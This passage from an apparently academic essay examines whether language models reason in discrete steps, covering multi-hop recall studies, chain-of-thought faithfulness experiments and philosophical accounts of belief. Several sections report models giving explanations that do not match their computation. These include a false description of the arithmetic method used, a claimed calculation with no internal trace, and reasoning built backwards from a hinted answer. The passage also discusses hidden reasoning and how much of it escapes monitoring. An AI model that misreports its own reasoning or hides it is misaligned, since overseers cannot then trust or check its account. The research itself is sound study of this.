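The opposites task can be done in either order, because a model could also translate "bogus" into Spanish first and then find the opposite. The Dallas question allows only one order, since a model can't use Texas to find "Austin" until it has identified Texas. It is natural to suppose that each hop takes place in a later group of layers than the one before. Liu and colleagues call this the hop-aligned circuits hypothesis. If e₀ is the subject of the question, rᵢ is a relation such as "capital of", and Fᵢ is the operation that some group of layers carries out, then

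eᵢ₊₁ = Fᵢ(eᵢ, rᵢ),

and each F is deeper in the model than the last.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found early evidence for this. They tested six models on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They excluded questions that a model could answer with part of the text missing, for example if it completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". They then used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which they could decode each entity.

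In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity (John Lennon) became decodable at the last token of "Imagine" at layer 8.9 on average. Information from that token reached the end of the prompt at about layer 10, and the answer (Yoko Ono) became decodable there at layer 13.5 on average. These averages cover only the cases where decoding worked, which was 46% for the bridge entity and 74% for the answer.

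When the model could recall both facts but got the question wrong, the bridge entity appeared later, at layer 11.9. Biran and colleagues suspected that by then the remaining layers no longer contained the fact needed for the second hop. To test this, they ran the prompt again and inserted a vector from a later layer into an earlier one, so that the earlier layers could process it. This "back-patching" corrected up to 66% of wrong answers, depending on the model and the token position. However, they counted an answer as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some of the corrections may be due to chance.

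The evidence was less clear at the end of the prompt, where the bridge entity became decodable slightly after the answer in LLaMA 3 8B (at layer 14.3) and in two of the other five models. This is compatible with the hypothesis if the model did the first hop at the earlier position and sent the result forward in a form that Patchscopes could not read. But in that case, the order of decoding does not reliably show the order of computation.

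*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) used the logit lens and found that, by layer 5 of the model it studied, the bridge entity was already highly probable at the position of the first relation. After that layer, the final answer became more probable at the position of the second relation. This fits the hypothesis, though again only for two-hop questions.

### Layer-order inversion

Liu and colleagues extended the test to questions with up to four hops. They used two models, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and MQuAKE, a set of questions that lists every intermediate fact. Their main analysis covered questions where the model got both the full question and each separate fact right. Llama 3 had 609 of these with two hops, 330 with three and 275 with four. GPT-J had only 42 with four hops.

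Researchers used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which each entity could be decoded, both at the last token of the subject and at the last token of the question. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer could be decoded at the end of the question from layer 4.24 on average, but the first bridge entity could not be decoded at the subject until layer 5.61. They call this layer-order inversion.

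| Hops | GPT-J: first bridge entity | GPT-J: answer | Llama 3: first bridge entity | Llama 3: answer | Llama 3: questions with the answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 69.8% |

If these layers reflect when the model formed each representation, the early answer signal cannot have come from the bridge entity, because vectors affect only deeper layers. The last column includes only questions where both entities were decodable. Even with two hops, where the averages show no inversion, the answer came first in more than a third of these questions, so the result does not come from a few extreme cases.

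The averages are weaker evidence. They show the answer appearing before the first bridge entity only for four-hop questions in Llama 3, and not for GPT-J at any length. Each average presumably leaves out questions where the entity was never decodable, so the two averages may cover different questions. The gap also depends on how the researchers filtered out noisy Patchscopes outputs. When they kept only the 10% of outputs most similar to the questions, the gap for four-hop questions shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17. When they filtered each question's outputs separately, it was 0.78.

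The method also accepts very faint signals. Liu and colleagues use a procedure from Biran and colleagues, in which the researcher inserts a vector at each layer of the second run in turn and generates three texts each time. A 32-layer model gives 96 texts per vector, and an entity counts as decodable if at least one of them names it.

### Recall, extraction and association

Liu and colleagues explain the inversion with a "recall-and-extract" account, in which the early layers use the words so far to retrieve many possibly relevant facts, and later attention layers select the answer from among them. The question's wording may make the answer appear before the model has worked out every bridge entity. They compare this early signal to an intuition, because it can influence the choice of answer without taking part in the earlier hops.

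They express this as a sum over possible routes. For a question x with k hops, the probability of the answer eₖ is roughly

A model may reach an answer through intermediate steps, directly from the prompt, or by some other route. The probability that it gives answer eₖ to prompt x is approximately the sum over these routes: P(eₖ | x) ≈ P(hops | x) · ∏ P(eᵢ | eᵢ₋₁, rᵢ) + P(direct | x) · P(eₖ | direct, x) + other routes. In the first term, the model takes the steps in order, deriving each entity eᵢ from the previous entity eᵢ₋₁ and the relation rᵢ.

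Suppose that the hop-by-hop route has a weight of 0.8 and each hop succeeds with probability 0.7, while the direct route has a weight of 0.2 and succeeds with probability 0.5. With two hops, the hop-by-hop route contributes 0.8 × 0.7² = 0.39 to the probability of a correct answer and the direct route contributes 0.10, about a fifth of the total. With four hops, the hop-by-hop route contributes only 0.19 and the direct route still contributes 0.10, which is now about a third. These numbers are invented, but they show why direct recall might matter more for longer questions and for models that are less reliable at each hop.

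Liu and colleagues tested whether the early signal affects the answer by adding noise to the subject of a question, then copying single activations from that disrupted run into a normal one. If copying an activation made the correct answer less probable, that activation had carried useful information. In GPT-J, early activations near the end of the question had more effect than those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, early activations near the end had much less effect than those at the subject.

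This does not match the decoding results very well. Llama 3 is the only model in which the answer appears, on average, before the first bridge entity, but its early activations at the end of the question matter least. In GPT-J these activations matter more, but the answer appears later. The experiment supports the claim that some models use early information at the end of a question, but not that the early answer in Llama 3 determines its output.

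The early answer may be only an association. A question that mentions a Japanese novelist and a capital city might immediately make "Tokyo" slightly more likely, even if the question turns out to be about the country where the novelist's translator was born. When the correct answer is "Tokyo", this looks like an early solution. Researchers could check by changing a relation in the middle of the question so that the correct answer becomes "Paris". If "Tokyo" still appeared early, the signal would not come from completed hops.

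An early association also doesn't show that the model skipped the hops. The model might favour "Tokyo" from the start, then identify each bridge entity and arrive at "Tokyo" again with more support. Back-patching doesn't settle whether the model skipped the hops either, because Biran and colleagues think it works by giving the second hop more layers, while Liu and colleagues think it works by strengthening early recall.

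### Arithmetic in order and in parallel

Association is less of a problem in arithmetic. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) causally tests possible intermediate steps in arithmetic because it is often harder to say exactly what a network should compute in language or vision.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that when Claude Opus 4.5 is given (4+17)*2+7, the J-lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 as depth increases. Interventions support the view that these values play a causal role.

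We would expect 49 to appear at the end, because the J-lens shows the predicted next word in the last few layers whatever the task. The most informative value is 21, because the model could have reached 42 without it by doubling each number separately and adding 8 to 34. The appearance of 21 before 42 therefore suggests that the model added first and then doubled, as a person would.

Lens readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the model, so they could have missed an earlier, fainter trace of 42 or 49. The result also comes from a single expression, and swaps of number words had a low success rate in other experiments with Claude. It doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' findings, which come from much smaller models, a different decoding method and questions about facts. A novelist's name may suggest the answer directly, whereas 4 and 17 do little to suggest 49 until the model has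 done some of the arithmetic.

Models do not always do arithmetic this way. Lindsey and colleagues' *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum's approximate size, while another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ends in 5. Later features combine the two results. For example, if the estimate is between 88 and 97, the sum must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

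People learn at school to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Haiku's two pathways do not follow that sequence, and neither requires the other's result. They still contain intermediate states with different contents, and the answer depends on both. A researcher who looked only for the schoolbook steps might wrongly conclude that the model had memorised the sum.

### Can a gradual or parallel step have a date?

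The steps of a computation can still be events when they branch into parallel pathways instead of following a single line. When one cook makes a sauce while another boils pasta, neither job comes before the other, but both have to happen before the meal is ready. Similarly, Haiku's estimate and its last digit both come before "95" but have no order between them.

Gradual computation is more awkward, because every layer adds something to the residual stream and a concept may build up over many of them. Suppose a researcher could measure how strongly a model represents Texas and Austin on a scale from 0 to 1, and obtained these invented results:

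| Layer | Texas | Austin |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 12 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The same computation can appear to produce "Austin" or Texas first, depending on how strong a concept must be to count as present. At a threshold of 0.1, "Austin" comes first, at layer 4. At 0.5, Texas comes first, at layer 8, and "Austin" follows at layer 16. A method that accepts one success in 96 attempts uses a very low threshold, so it could detect "Austin" before Texas even if the model strongly represented Texas many layers before it strongly represented "Austin".

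A researcher can reduce this problem by comparing the concepts' strengths at every layer instead of relying on where each first appears. If one concept is stronger than the other throughout, the choice of threshold doesn't affect their order. She can also edit each concept at different depths to find the range of layers where the edit changes the answer, as the J-lens researchers did with their swaps. This dates a step to a period rather than a moment, as we do with many ordinary events. A witness may not know the exact second a crowd formed, but may know that it formed between noon and one o'clock and that the police arrived afterwards.

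It is also harder to attribute an answer to an intermediate step when a model uses several routes at once. A single forward pass involves no chance, and several routes can contribute to the same answer, although Liu and colleagues' formula gives each route a probability, which could suggest that the model takes different routes on different occasions. Suppose a direct link from Dallas gives "Austin" a lead of 2 points over every other word, and the route through Texas adds another 3. The model would still say "Austin" with only one of these routes. The statement "the model answered 'Austin' because it thought of Texas" is therefore only partly true, even though the route through Texas supplied more than half of the lead.

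## Is the written chain of thought a record of the reasoning behind the answer?

A model can also write "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" before it gives its answer. Researchers call such text a chain of thought, and developers train reasoning models to write long ones, which can run to hundreds of steps on a hard problem. Anyone reading the text can see that the word "Texas" occurred in that run, without using a probe or a lens. The model computes everything it writes afterwards partly from that word.

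The written steps are therefore events, and they appear before the final answer. But this doesn't show that they produced the answer, or that they contributed to it in the way their wording suggests.

### What a written step can do

A written step may be part of the computation that produces the answer. If a model cannot name the capital of the state containing Dallas in one forward pass, it can write "Texas" first and then only has to find the capital of Texas. A step may instead report, accurately or not, a computation that took place elsewhere. The model may have computed "Austin" before it wrote anything, and then mentioned Texas because explanations of this kind usually mention the state. Some steps, such as "Okay, let's see", presumably do neither.

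A sentence in the chain of thought can both record a reasoning step and contribute to later ones. If the model works out internally that Dallas is in Texas, writing "Texas" records that result and makes it available to later forward passes.

Researchers have three ways to tell these roles apart. They can delete a step, keep the rest of the text, and let the model continue. They can alter the step, for example by changing "Texas" to "California". Or they can resample, letting the model continue many times from just before the step and from just after it, and compare how often the model reaches the same answer.

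| Role of the step | Delete it | Alter it | Resample before and after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the computation | Answer suffers, unless the model redoes the step | Answer changes to match | Answer becomes more likely, if the model might have missed the step |
| Reports a computation done elsewhere | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same, unless the model defers to the altered text | No change |
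| Does neither | Answer stays the same, though the wording may change | Nothing for the answer to match | Usually no change |

Each test can give misleading results. If the sentence about Texas is deleted, the model may work out the state again. If the text is edited to say "Dallas is in California", the model may answer "Sacramento" even if it did not use the sentence about Texas in the original run, just as swapping internal activations can trigger a route that the model was not using. Resampling avoids unnatural text, but it finds the steps that the model might have missed, which are not always the ones it needed.

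### Can readers tell which sentence a later one depends on?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted sentences from chains of thought to test how well people understand them. They had two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, solve the same 15 easy school mathematics problems. They then deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write a later "target" sentence again. The models always chose their most likely next word, so chance could not cause a difference. If the new sentence clearly differed in meaning, the target depended on the deleted sentence.

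Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. Each question showed the text up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which changed the target when deleted. Participants also saw how the changed target would begin. They chose the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and nobody scored above 48%. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

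One of the problems is about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". A reader might have picked the earlier sentence that restates the problem and mentions 60 metres, but deleting that one made no difference, presumably because the distance was still in the problem itself.

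In this example, the model would probably have reached 540 metres by either path, but Levy and colleagues measured changes in the next sentence, not in the answer. A deleted sentence also counts as having no influence if the same information appears elsewhere, even though the model may have read it from that sentence in the original run. The low scores are therefore good evidence that readers cannot predict the effect of a deletion, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model solved the problem.

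Participants also scored much higher on DeepSeek-R1's texts (38%) than on Qwen-3's (21%). Levy and colleagues chose problems that both models could solve easily, so the models may not have needed most of what they wrote. With harder problems, the dependencies might be closer to those a reader expects.

### Which steps change the chance of reaching the answer?

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect on the answer by resampling. They define the importance of a step as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

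advantage = P(same answer | text up to and including the step) − P(same answer | text before the step).

The paper's opening example comes from a model's attempt at a competition geometry problem. One sentence in the chain of thought raised a possible error in setting up the problem, and this did not change the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer. A later sentence raised a possible error in the coordinates of point A. That step uncovered a wrong sign and increased the chance from about 52% to about 94%, although the two sentences look equally important on the page.

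Du and colleagues' main experiments tested three small Qwen3 models on 180 problems from six mathematics benchmarks, with ten responses to each problem. They generated 50 continuations from each step to estimate the chance of an answer. When that chance is near one half, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which would make comparisons between individual pairs of neighbouring steps unreliable. They therefore looked for places where the chance moved to a new level and stayed there. They called a step consequential if the true change had at least a 95% probability of exceeding 10 points.

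Only about 2% of steps in the smallest model's responses were consequential, and the share was even lower when it used its extended thinking mode. In responses that reached a wrong answer, the step that stated the answer was the most likely to be consequential. Du and colleagues suggest that the model, with its thinking mode off, often made up a wrong answer at the very end without working towards it in earlier steps.

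They then tested whether other language models could identify the consequential steps from the text. They gave some models only instructions and trained others on thousands of measured steps. Random guessing would score about 0.02, and even a perfect judge could score only about 0.6 because the correct labels were themselves estimates from samples. On new problems from the same benchmarks, the trained models scored 0.28–0.30 for responses with wrong answers but only 0.065–0.10 for those with correct answers. After training, larger models did little better than small ones, which suggests that the judges' lack of skill was not the main difficulty.

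The better result on wrong answers may be partly spurious, since a judge can score well there by picking the step that states the answer. The text could be accurate despite the poor result on correct answers, because a step's advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, and the text contains little information about that. Similarly, a reader of a correct published proof usually cannot tell which line took the mathematician a week to find.

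A step can be necessary yet have no advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression that it always gets right. Working out one part of the expression doesn't raise the chance of success, which was already 100%, but a mistake there could have made the answer wrong. In the Dallas case, "Dallas is in Texas" would have almost no advantage for any model that reliably writes it.

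Du and colleagues also found that, with thinking mode on, the share of responses in which a correct answer was more likely than not from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They describe such problems as "effectively solved before the response begins", but the estimate comes from continuations in which the model goes on to write out its working. The model may therefore be likely to succeed from the start and still need the written working, just as someone who always gets long multiplication right with a pencil may be unable to do it without one.

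An experiment with a planted suggestion gives better evidence of reasoning that merely follows a verdict. The researchers gave the smallest model, with thinking mode on, 100 stories whose authors most people judged to be in the wrong, with and without a cue suggesting the opposite. The model reached the suggested verdict in 37% of cases without the cue and 95% with it. At least one consequential step appeared in 58% of its responses without the cue, compared with 15% with it. A verdict on a short story needs no long calculation, so in most of the cued responses the cue probably determined the verdict and the text gave reasons for it.

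### When the account does not match the computation

Researchers can sometimes use interpretability to compare what a model writes about its reasoning with its internal computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 through parallel pathways, one estimating the sum and another computing its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain arithmetic by imitating human explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without them.

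Haiku gave this false explanation after its answer, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer. The case shows that a model's account of its own method can come from what people usually write about such methods. It does not show that working written before an answer is false. If Haiku had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", it could have used the written 1 to find the tens digit, and those words would have described part of what it did. They still would not have shown how it got from 6 and 9 to 15.

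The same researchers also examined the reasoning Claude wrote before its answer. In a problem that required the square root of 0.64, they found active features for the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64, as Claude's text implied. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but they found no sign of it. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so the calculation may have happened undetected.

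The researchers also gave Claude a hint about the answer to a hard problem, and it sometimes worked backwards, finding intermediate steps that would lead to the suggested answer. The steps appear before the answer in the text, but the suggested answer determined them. Altering one of those steps might still change what Claude writes next, since Claude goes on to calculate with the invented number. So a written step can affect the final words without being the reason for the answer, and a researcher would also have to vary the hint to discover this.

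### Written working as a substitute for internal steps

On some problems, writing out the steps does seem to reduce the work the model does internally. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that ablation reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on mathematics problems less when the model wrote out its working.

The procedure may have contributed to this difference, because it did not remove the directions for the ten most likely next words. When a model is about to write "21" as an intermediate result, "21" is probably one of those words, so the ablation keeps it. But if the model has to represent 21 without writing it on the way to 49, the ablation can remove it. This is compatible with the idea that writing replaces internal storage, since a model that writes a number down needs to represent it only long enough to write it. However, it means the ablation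 did not damage the two ways of solving the problem equally.

### Computation across filler tokens

A chain of thought may help a model both through what its words say and because each additional token gives the model another position at which to compute. Deleting a sentence removes both the words and these positions. To separate the two effects, a researcher can replace the words with meaningless tokens while keeping the number of positions the same.

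Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, did this by inserting filler, such as dots or "1 2 3 4 5", between a question and the model's answer. They tested two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, without letting them write any reasoning. One kind of question asked for a fact plus a number, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. Another asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. A third asked for a letter in an unnamed word, and a fourth gave a chain of equations with random numbers.

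| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Letter of an unnamed word | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, so the improvement did not come from the filler's meaning. Filler placed before the question did not help, as we would expect if the model uses the extra positions to work on what it has read. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition, so the effect is not universal.

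When the models had to recall two numerical facts and add them, the logit lens showed the first number most clearly near the start of the filler and the second further on. The sum appeared in late layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the answer wrong, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so it seems to have recalled the facts and failed to add them.

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depended on this content by editing the model's KV cache, which stores what each position makes available to later positions through self-attention. They paired questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied only the entries for the filler positions from one run into the other. When the filler was 100 dots, the source run's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's candidate answers, but became its actual answer only 13% of the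 time. It is hard to see why the copied entries would promote that answer in particular unless they carried information about it.

A further test linked the effect to the positions where the first number was readable with the lens. For questions with two facts and 50 dots, transplanting all the filler moved the other run's answer up by 70 ranks. Transplanting only the 12 readable positions moved it up by 65, and transplanting the remaining positions moved it by 12. This meets the use condition better than decoding or a general increase in accuracy could, because the readable positions also produced most of the effect.

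Brauer and colleagues compared filler dots with written working on the chain of equations. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each intermediate value became readable just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values were spread over the filler but appeared in the same order of depth as when the model answered immediately. The dots seem to have given a single forward pass more room for computation, while written steps divided the problem among several passes. The comparison covers one task, and Brauer and colleagues do not claim that the two methods are different algorithms.

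A reader would learn nothing about the calculation from the dots, even though the positions they occupy helped produce the answer. The same could be true of ordinary sentences. A model might write "let me think about this carefully" and use the positions of those words to add two numbers. The sentence would then help produce the answer, but not because of what it means. Deleting it could make the answer worse even if replacing it with dots might not. The experiments show that models can compute this way when they have no other text to use, but they don't measure how often models do so while writing real reasoning.

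### How much sequential work can go unwritten?

Filler gives a model more positions but no more layers, so a long enough sequence of steps that each depend on the last still has to pass through written tokens. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) use this limit to measure how much step-by-step work a model could do without writing anything readable.

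A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between one interpretable point in its computation and the next. Each operation is elementary, acting on one or two numbers, and operations that do not depend on each other can happen at the same time. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because two pairs can be added at once and then the two results. The depth is measured on the shallowest arrangement of operations, of reasonable size, that computes the same function. The limit on size excludes giant lookup tables like Block's, which could otherwise replace a long computation with a short one.

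Finding the shallowest arrangement is usually impractical, but any arrangement that works gives an upper limit. If the input and output tokens count as interpretable, the limit is 4,490 for the smallest of the Gemma 3 models they studied, with about a billion parameters, and 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. For the largest model at a text length of T tokens, the formula is

depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 log₂ T,

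so doubling the length of the text adds only 20. This agrees with the idea that filler allows more work in parallel but hardly any more work in sequence.

Other designs could allow much longer chains of hidden reasoning. In a recurrent network, which passes its internal state from one token to the next, the limit on hidden steps grows in proportion to the length of the text. Some researchers have proposed models that feed their final vector back into the first layer in place of a written word. If nobody can interpret those vectors, the limit is multiplied by the number of vectors fed back. A model with a lasting memory that stores unreadable activations may have no limit.

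We can't tell from these figures how many reasoning steps fit in a forward pass. One step, such as recalling that Dallas is in Texas, may use hundreds of elementary operations, and nobody knows how to convert between the two. Two steps evidently fit, since models answer many two-hop questions without writing anything first. For such questions a chain of thought is optional and may be no more than a report. If a problem needs a long enough sequence of dependent steps, the model must write some of them down, in some form, to solve it.

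The measure also depends on which points someone counts as interpretable. A dot is a token, but a reader learns nothing from it, and a model could in principle learn to hide information in ordinary-looking sentences. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind judged in 2026 that chains of thought are likely still quite interpretable, because training on human text has so far shaped them more than training for correct answers. They added that this may change if developers significantly expand training for correct answers.

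## Is a model's reasoning better described as a set of dispositions?

A critic could accept that replacing a model's internal representation of Texas with that of California changes its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", and still deny that the model thought of Texas. The critic would say that "it worked out the state first" summarizes how the model answers many prompts, and that anyone who looks for a matching event inside the model has misunderstood the phrase.

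The case for describing a model's reasoning as a set of dispositions rests on five claims. To believe or infer something is to be prone to respond in certain ways, and neither requires an inner episode. A description of a pattern of responses can be true even if nothing inside the system corresponds to it. Neural networks do not store information in separate items, so no single item could be active in one run and inactive in the next. The methods that claim to find such items are too fragile to trust. Finally, words such as "believe" and "infer" are naturally used of people and animals, and it is unclear when, if ever, they apply to a model.

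### From believing to inferring

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle described someone who believes the ice is thin. She skates warily, warns other people, and agrees when they say it is thin. Ryle thought that believing consists in being prone to do such things, so we need not look for a separate event of believing.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sorts later versions of this view by the dispositions they include. Narrow versions include only dispositions to behave and to enter other mental states. Ruth Barcan Marcus, for instance, held that someone believes something if she is disposed to act as if it were so, given her desires, needs and circumstances. Wide versions add dispositions to have conscious experiences. Schwitzgebel holds a wide version, on which anything that has only part of the usual profile is a borderline believer. On this version, a language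 model with the right behaviour and the right transitions between internal states would be at least a borderline believer, whether or not it had experiences.

These theories leave room for events, because a disposition to enter another mental state shows itself when the thinker enters that state, which happens at a particular time. A strict dispositionalist can answer that those states are themselves only patterns in behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that Robert Stalnaker, another defender of the narrow view, identifies mental states by their roles in explaining behaviour.

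Inference is harder than belief to describe as a disposition, because we can ask when someone worked out that the streets were wet, but it would be odd to ask what time of day she was believing it. Ryle's answer was that we use words like "deduction" to assess finished arguments, not to report something that happened in the thinker. A dispositionalist could also say that to infer is to acquire one disposition because of another. If someone learns at noon that it rained and avoids the puddles from then on, we can date her inference without mentioning any inner episode.

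The difficulty is in the word "because". Suppose that the quiz contestant who memorised "Austin" can also work it out, and does so whenever her memory fails. She remembers the answer on Monday, but on Tuesday her mind goes blank, so she thinks of Texas and gets to Austin from there. Her general dispositions and her reply are the same on both days, but she made an inference only on Tuesday. The dispositionalist can reply that if she had wrongly believed Dallas was in Oklahoma, she would have said "Oklahoma City" on Tuesday but not on Monday. That is correct, but it is true because of what was going on in her on Tuesday.

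A model processes the same prompt the same way every time, so it could not answer one prompt from memory on one occasion and by reasoning on another. It might still answer a familiar wording of "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" from memory and an unusual wording by first identifying Texas. It would output "Austin" in both cases, so its outputs alone would not show the difference.

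### The queen that comes out early

Daniel Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. Dennett concluded that a description of what a system thinks can be true and predictive even if nothing inside the system corresponds to it.

This is an example of interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if we can make sense of its behaviour by attributing them. Dennett wrote that any system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, interpretationists like Dennett exclude thermometers by also requiring that the attribution explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. If the view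 extends to reasoning, "the model identifies the state first" could be true of a model that answers geography questions through thousands of separate associations.

Dennett's example shows only that some true descriptions lack an inner counterpart. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a contrasting case, a simulated town called Smallville, where a language model controls the characters and a file records each character's observations, goals and plans as sentences. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. An interpreter could attribute the goal from this behaviour alone, as the chess programmer did. But the character's file also states the goal, and deleting that sentence would presumably stop the planning, whereas the chess program contains no sentence whose deletion would stop it from bringing its queen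 out early.

The two claims also differ in scope. "It wants its queen out early" describes a tendency over many games, not an event. The claim that a model thought of Texas in a certain run is more like the claim that the chess program considered moving its queen to h5 on its third move. A record of the positions the program examined would settle whether it considered that move. It could have done so even though no part of the program represents the general aim of getting the queen out early.

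### Can a distributed network use one belief and not another?

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that common sense treats beliefs as separable causes. In their example, a butler tells a detective that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. The detective believes that the hotel has closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. He concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief could have led him to this conclusion, and it makes sense to suppose that he used only one of them.

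Ramsey and his co-authors trained a small network to judge whether sixteen sentences, such as "dogs have fur", were true. When they trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more, its weights were different throughout. No weight or group of weights stored a particular sentence, and every answer drew on what the network had learned about all of them. The researchers concluded that it makes no sense to ask which stored belief produced an answer. They argued that if brains work the same way, there are no beliefs of the kind that common sense describes.

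Their argument is about what a network stores. They rejected the idea that activation patterns could be the missing beliefs, because beliefs last longer than activation patterns. That is a good reason not to identify activations with standing beliefs, but it is no objection to identifying them with passing thoughts, which are also brief.

Selective interventions now provide something close to what Ramsey and his co-authors thought was missing. In the experiment with the Spanish passage, replacing the representation of Spanish with that of French changed which author Claude named but not the language in which it continued the text. Claude therefore used the Spanish representation in one task but not in the other, just as one of the detective's two beliefs was in use while the other was idle.

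The separation is incomplete, since directions for related concepts overlap, many swaps fail, and the part of a concept's vector outside the J-space can also affect the answer. But the common-sense view requires only that one belief can matter to a conclusion when another does not, which is compatible with beliefs influencing each other. The 1990 network also had just four hidden units between its input and output, which left it little room to keep concepts apart, while a residual stream has thousands of dimensions. The interventions therefore rebut the argument as it applies to activations, although they do not show whether the weights contain "Dallas is in Texas" as a separate item.

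### Standing structure behind the answers

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) gives a possible answer to that question about the weights by applying the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge to language models. On this account, a system tacitly knows a rule only if one internal mechanism, which Davies called a causal common factor, handles all the cases the rule covers. The rule doesn't have to be written down somewhere for the system to look up, but behaving in accordance with it isn't enough. For example, if a network correctly tells cats from dogs, its behaviour may fit both the rule "pointy ears mean cat" and the rule "slit pupils mean cat", and its correct answers give no reason to prefer one rule over the other.

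A network might answer "Paris" to many prompts about where the Eiffel Tower is. It could have memorised an answer to each prompt separately, or it could use a single mechanism for all of them. The answers might be the same in both cases, but an intervention would distinguish the two cases. Altering the shared mechanism would change every answer about the tower's location, whereas altering one memorised answer would leave the others unchanged.

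Davies doubted that networks with distributed representations could have tacit knowledge, because they represent the same thing differently in different contexts. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee", so the two patterns may share nothing that could trigger a common mechanism. Budding replies that the patterns only need to be close to each other. If inputs with similar meanings produce nearby vectors, one mechanism can process them all.

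Her evidence comes from Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 edited a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change generally carried over to paraphrases of the original prompt and left unrelated facts unchanged. Budding considers this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over, and some affected other facts. Hase and colleagues also later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the tracing method Meng and colleagues used may not show where the mechanism is.

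Tacit knowledge is dispositional, since it persists between runs and manifests when a prompt requires it. But researchers can't infer it from a model's correct answers, so Budding's account, though dispositional, requires them to examine the model's internals.

Beckmann and Queloz also look for understanding in a model's internal organisation, where they distinguish three levels. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of a thing through one internal feature, and it understands the state of the world if it connects such features into facts. It has principled understanding if it replaces memorised facts with a compact procedure that generates them. They use this scheme to reject the view that language models only match surface patterns, as an enlarged version of Block's lookup-table machine would.

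They also emphasise that simpler mechanisms remain when a model acquires better ones. They recommend asking which mechanism performs a given task, rather than how much language models understand in general. A model may therefore understand a great deal about American geography and still answer the Dallas question by producing "Austin" from memory.

Some of Beckmann and Queloz's evidence is about dispositions. When researchers fixed Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this to show that the feature causes the output and doesn't just correlate with it. No ordinary prompt would activate the feature so strongly, so the experiment directly shows only what the feature can do under an extreme condition. It is indirect evidence of what the feature does when someone asks about bridges.

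### Are internal methods too fragile?

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that looking inside a model can establish what it believes, wants or intends. Researchers typically find an internal state, check it against a list of features that beliefs should have, and call it a belief if it matches. Friedman and Duede argue that this procedure does not rule out other descriptions of the same state.

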